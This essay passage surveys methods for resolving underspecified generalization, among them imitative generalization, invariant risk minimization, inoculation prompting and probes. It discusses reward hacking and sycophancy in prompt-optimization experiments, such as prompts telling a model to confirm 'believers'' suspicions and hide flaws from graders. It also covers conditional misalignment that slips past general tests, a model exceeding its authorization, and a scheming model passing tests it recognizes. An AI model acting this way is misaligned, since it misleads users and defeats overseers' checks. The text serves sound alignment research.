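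D-REX is relevant to questions beyond human ability because it extrapolates from poor and mediocre examples to good ones. We could rank answers from a confused beginner's to an expert's, then ask for something better still. But truth and persuasiveness to experts might both rise along that scale, and the ranking would not determine which of them the model should extrapolate. Varied data can separate two rules only if some labelled example distinguishes them, and no collection of expert-labelled questions, however varied, distinguishes "true" from "what an expert would accept".

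### Models trained to disagree

Developers can also use the unlabelled inputs in D* to find out which labels they need. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They train one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which has to fit D. On the unlabelled inputs, training also pushes the heads' predictions to be statistically independent. It does this by penalizing their mutual information, which for two heads with predictions a and b is

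I = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of predictions, and it is zero when the two heads' predictions are statistically independent. Another penalty keeps each head's mix of labels similar to the mix in D, so that a head cannot satisfy the first penalty by giving every input the same label. People then label a few inputs on which the heads disagree, and the developers keep the head that does best on them.

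Suppose half the dogs in D* look like wolves, and half the dogs of each kind stand on snow. The dog rule and the snow rule then have zero mutual information, so training can find both. One correctly labelled husky on grass is enough to choose between them. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, going with the majority of five labels gives the wrong rule less than 1% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues tried a similar method on CoinRun. It produced two candidate rewards, and a person chose the one for the coin.

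This assumes that one of the heads learns the intended rule, and whether it does depends on the mix of inputs in D*. If 90% of the wolf-like dogs in D* stood on snow and 90% of the others stood on grass, the two rules would have 0.53 bits of mutual information. The penalty would then discourage this pair of rules, and training might replace one of them with a rule irrelevant to the task.

The method also needs labels that people can trust. In the vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator disagree about thefts that leave no visible trace, and nobody can say which is right. The disagreement is still a useful warning, because the operators could refuse to act on any answer where the heads differ.

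### Letting people do the generalizing

Imitative generalization addresses the second premise, that the network's inductive bias determines which rule it learns when several fit equally well. Christiano proposed it because he thinks that bias is wrong for safety and that people's sense of what is plausible would be better.

If D were small, people could study it themselves and then label a random sample of D*. A network trained on their labels would face no distribution shift, because its training examples would come from D* itself. But D may contain billions of examples, so Christiano proposes searching by machine for an explanation, z, that gives people what they would have learned from D.

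In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), Barnes sets out a simplified version:

1. People judge how plausible various explanations z are, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People take an explanation as given and judge how probable each label in D would be if it were true. A second model learns to predict these judgements.
3. A search finds z*, the explanation with the highest value of log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum covers every input x in D with its label y.
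4. People use z* to label a random sample of D*.
5. A third model learns from those labels and then labels the rest of D*.

As the search reaches new kinds of explanation, people have to provide new judgements so that the first two models never work far from their training data. Barnes suggests asking people which of two explanations, or which of two labels, is more likely, so that they don't have to state probabilities.

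By Bayes' rule, the score in step 3 is the logarithm of z's probability given D, plus a constant. The search is therefore for the explanation that people would find most probable if they could take in all of D. In imitative generalization, people make the predictions from z, so a z that does not help them fit D gets a low score. If a forecasting system were instead rewarded for making accurate predictions and giving plausible explanations, nothing would force it to use those explanations to make its predictions.

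The table applies the score to three explanations of the label "husky", using invented priors. D contains 1,000 photographs, and people give each correct label a probability of 0.98 under all three explanations. Logarithms are to base 2.

| Explanation z | People's prior | Log prior | Fit to D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | 1 in 100 | −6.6 | −29.1 | −35.8 |
| A wolf-like dog on snow | 1 in 10,000 | −13.3 | −29.1 | −42.4 |
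| Any picture whose lower half is mostly white | 1 in 1,000,000 | −19.9 | −29.1 | −49.1 |

The dog rule is ahead of the whiteness rule by 13.3 bits, or odds of 10,000 to 1. People who use the dog rule will correctly label a husky on grass, and the final model will learn from those labels. A network in which the dog rule takes thousands of extra bits would have learned the whiteness rule instead.

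The human prior's advantage can disappear if one explanation is slightly easier to apply. Whiteness is easy to judge, while a dog's shape may be unclear in some photographs. If people gave the correct labels a probability of 0.99 under the whiteness rule and 0.98 under the dog rule, the whiteness rule would gain 0.015 bits per photograph and overtake the dog rule after about 910 photographs. A better description of the breed might prevent this. But in a dataset of billions, even a tiny difference in how well people can apply two explanations would outweigh almost any prior.

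The last two steps restore the ordinary test guarantee, because developers can hold back some of the D* labels as a test. But the test only measures how often the final model disagrees with people using z*. If z* is wrong, the model can score perfectly and still be wrong about D*.

### What an explanation would have to contain

Barnes calls the method more a research proposal than an algorithm. She says the main difficulty is representing z, which has to hold everything a network could learn from D and still make sense to people. She considers two forms for z.

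The first option is text, but a complete explanation might be too long for anyone to read, and some knowledge is hard to put into words. Showing someone a few huskies is probably much easier than describing one, and people are at least good at seeing. It is far less clear how written instructions could help a person predict how a protein folds. Text is also hard to search because there is no gradient to follow from one wording to a better one. A model could narrow the search by learning to imitate explanations that people propose.

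The second form is a neural network with notes explaining its parts, such as which unit detects dogs' ears. People could then leave low-level vision to the network. Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label photographs. Written instructions would have to describe calculations on every pixel, but with an annotated network the person could check whether the units for pointed ears and a fluffy coat were active.

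The notes might be false. A snow detector labelled "husky detector" would fit D just as well as a real husky detector. Barnes hopes people would give the mislabelled detector a low prior after seeing that it responds without any sign of ears, tail or fur. They would have to understand the network well enough to notice this, and she says it is unclear what kind of notes would let them.

People would also have to judge how plausible a very large z is, but they can consider only a few claims at a time. If z consisted of 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 1 in 23,000. Real claims depend on one another, and people may not see how they do when judging them in small groups.

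The probabilities of pairs of claims are not enough to tell a possible explanation from an impossible one. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, let A be "the first coin lands heads" and B be "the second coin lands heads". If C is "the coins match", each pair of these claims has a probability of ¼, and so do all three together. If C is "the coins differ", each pair still has a probability of ¼, but all three cannot be true at once.

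A person following written rules may also perform worse than a network trained directly on D, which would tempt developers to use the network instead. Christiano hopes to go beyond unaided human judgement with amplification, in which AI assistants help a person work through a question in parts, or with debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides. The explanation could then be as large as a library, with the debaters quoting only the passages they need. Both methods are unproven, and they would still limit z to what people and their assistants can understand. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues do not think imitative generalization alone would expose tampering that relies on unknown physics.

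Even with a perfect z*, the final model could still fail in rare cases, because it is a neural network. Christiano also expects it to remain vulnerable to specially altered images. If the network that searched for z had aims of its own, it might favour an explanation that served them, and people would have to find the problem by examining z.

### Lessons stored in a readable prompt

There seem to be few direct tests of imitative generalization. A commenter on *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and colleagues, 2026) knew of no empirical work on it, but saw big similarities between it and the paper's experiments.

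Biddulph and colleagues improve a language model by changing its instructions instead of its parameters. One model attempts many training tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. A second model reads the attempts and rewards, then proposes better instructions. The process repeats, and each round keeps the instructions that earn the most reward. The prompt, which plays the role of z, should then contain whatever the system has learned, so people can read it and delete what they do not want.

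The researchers tested this on three tasks whose rewards they had designed to be exploitable. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model earned reward by following it. In the second, simulated users described mistaken or speculative ideas. The model earned more by agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice in the past and by correcting those who had been sceptical. In the third, the model built chains of linked words and had to criticize its own work, which gave it an incentive to hide flaws from the grader.

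Prompts that led to frequent cheating usually described the cheating openly. One prompt instructed the model to sort users into "skeptics" and "believers", and to confirm the believers' suspicions. Models that learned to cheat about as often through ordinary reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When a language model removed the instructions that described cheating, cheating generally fell, and performance on what the researchers wanted rose because the prompts also contained legitimate advice.

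The experiment only partly matches imitative generalization. A language model applied the instructions, so the model's inductive bias still determined what they meant in unfamiliar cases. The lessons were judged acceptable or not after the search, whereas Barnes would include that judgement in the score. The rewards also favoured cheating, so the experiment showed conflicts between the score and good behaviour. Studying underspecification would require a task on which honest and dishonest instructions earned the same reward. Repeating the experiment with different seeds, as another reader proposed, would at least show whether the search keeps arriving at the same instructions.

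The edits also missed some bad behaviour. A prompt that recommended words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" still led the model to support users' delusions, although no sentence in it said to do so. If a model cheated before the search began, the prompt might never mention the cheating. In two of the three tasks, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. The researchers partly closed the gap by showing the second model examples from a system trained by reinforcement learning.

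The most practical use of the search may be as a check before ordinary training. Developers could read the resulting prompt to find out which tricks the reward encourages, then correct the reward. They would not have to rely on the prompt in the final product.

### Rewarding what stays the same

The third premise is that nobody chose the inductive bias for safety. One way to choose it is to favour features whose relation to the label stays the same across several sources of data. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their method divides the model into a part Φ that extracts features and a part w that turns features into labels. It then looks for

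the lowest total loss over all sources, such that the same w is the best choice for Φ on every source.

Suppose snow indicates the right label for 90% of the photographs in one collection and 80% in another. The dog's body indicates it for 75% in both, because some photographs are blurred. Ordinary training will rely mainly on snow. But the best weight for snow differs between the collections, so the constraint excludes snow and leaves the body. In a third collection, where snow indicates the right label for only 10% of the photographs, relying on snow gives 10% accuracy, while relying on the body still gives 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues used the same proportions in a test with coloured digits. Their method raised accuracy on the shifted data from about 17% to about 67%.

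*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) later introduced DomainBed, a shared set of image datasets, and used it to compare many such methods under the same tuning rules. Ordinary training, tuned with equal care, matched the specialized methods.

This result probably reflects the difficulty of choosing settings, such as how strongly to penalize a feature that varies. If developers choose them by held-out accuracy on the training sources, they tend to pick a weak penalty, because relying on snow improves accuracy there. If they choose them by accuracy on the new source, they need the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The method also assumes that unwanted features vary between the training sources. "What an expert would accept" predicts expert labels equally well in every source, so the method does not favour the truth over it.

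### Telling the model what to blame

Inoculation prompting, which reduced the spread of misbehaviour from reward hacking, also works on other flawed data. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) demonstrates this with training answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model that it always speaks Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

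The likely explanation is that the instruction leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model gives a bad training answer a probability of 0.001, and an instruction to misbehave raises this to 0.9. The loss on the answer falls from about 10 bits to 0.15. In a simple model with two possible answers, each training step pushes towards the bad answer in proportion to one minus its probability, which falls from 0.999 to 0.1. The model can fit the examples by following the instruction, without becoming more inclined to misbehave in general.

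This is a direct way to choose between two policies that fit the same answers, and it takes almost no extra work. But developers have to know what is wrong with their data to name it. They would also have to be sure that the behaviour stays tied to the instruction, and that nothing in ordinary use resembles the instruction closely enough to trigger the behaviour.

Dubinski and colleagues found in 2026 that common fixes can leave conditional misalignment, which is misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. General tests are poor at detecting it. If the triggering context occurs in one request in 1,000, a test of 44 randomly chosen requests has only about a 4% chance of including it. A test of 1,000 requests still has a 37% chance of missing it. A low misalignment score after a fix could therefore mean that the fix worked, or that the test did not include the triggering context. Developers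 can improve their chances of detecting the misbehaviour by testing prompts that resemble the bad training data or the inoculation instruction.

Training only the later layers of a network also changes its inductive bias, but experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues showed that this kind of restriction can limit the spread of unsafe advice without reducing sycophancy.

### Tests built from requirements

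The fourth premise is that nobody can check the result where it matters. Developers can sometimes get around the lack of right answers by testing whether the model's behaviour meets a requirement they have written down. For example, they might require that the breed the model predicts for a dog should not depend on where the dog stands. They can then take unlabelled photographs from D*, replace the snow with grass, and count how often the model changes its answer, without needing to know any of the breeds.

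The snow rule fails this test immediately. If editing 10,000 random photographs never changes a model's answer, the usual calculation puts the true rate of such changes below about 3 in 10,000 for edited photographs of the same kind. Unlike an ordinary held-out score, this result applies to D* itself.

Such tests measure consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. A human simulator would meet a requirement that the answer not depend on how the question is worded, as long as the wording does not mislead the people it simulates. Requirements that distinguish a human simulator from an honest model are much harder to write, because the writer has to know how the two would differ.

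When retrained copies of a model behave differently, developers can keep a copy that meets their requirements. If one copy in ten meets them, training 22 copies gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. The number of copies needed rises quickly with the number of requirements. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, only about one in 1,000 meets them all. Developers also need a fresh test for the copy they keep. Selection cannot help when every copy has the same fault, as happened when the hundred BERT models all got the same passive sentences wrong.

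Stress tests are good at finding the problems they target, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authorization. But general questions did not reveal the dishonesty of the models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat. A scheming model that can recognize a test could pass even a more specific one.

### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internals could in principle overcome this last limitation. A direct translator and a human simulator may give identical answers to every question people can check, but they compute those answers differently. A tool that showed whether an answer came from the model's knowledge of the diamond or from its knowledge of people could tell the two apart without needing a case where their answers differ.

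Barnes describes a related proposal called Microscope AI, in which researchers train a network, work out what it has learned, and pass that knowledge on to people without using the network to make decisions. This would let researchers find a concept that generalizes badly before relying on it. She mentions that a team at OpenAI learned a lot about dog breeds by studying pictures of what the units in image networks respond to. Like imitative generalization, the proposal requires that everything important in a network can be put into a form people understand, and nobody has shown that this is possible for a large model.

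Current tools are useful but fall well short of that. The truth probe in *Social Priors* typically caught only half of the falsehoods at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, then among 100,000 answers it would flag about 50 of the 100 lies and about 1,000 honest answers, so only around 5% of its warnings would be correct. Those warnings could still help decide which answers to investigate first, but the lack of a warning would not justify trusting an answer.

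A model's written reasoning is easier to inspect than its internal activity, but Biddulph and colleagues point out that a model may not write any reasoning, or may make a simple decision without mentioning it. They also note that reviewers see its reasoning only on the tasks that have come up so far, so a strategy it uses only on unusual inputs can remain hidden.

A further weakness of probes is that they are themselves rules fitted to labelled examples. Developers train a truth probe on statements whose truth people know, then apply it to statements whose truth they do not know, which repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. The smaller problem may be easier, because a weighted sum of activations can represent far fewer rules than a large network, and researchers can study each one closely. But the probe that Canavan and colleagues fitted to number comparisons sorted political statements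 mainly by their leaning, even though its training labels were correct.
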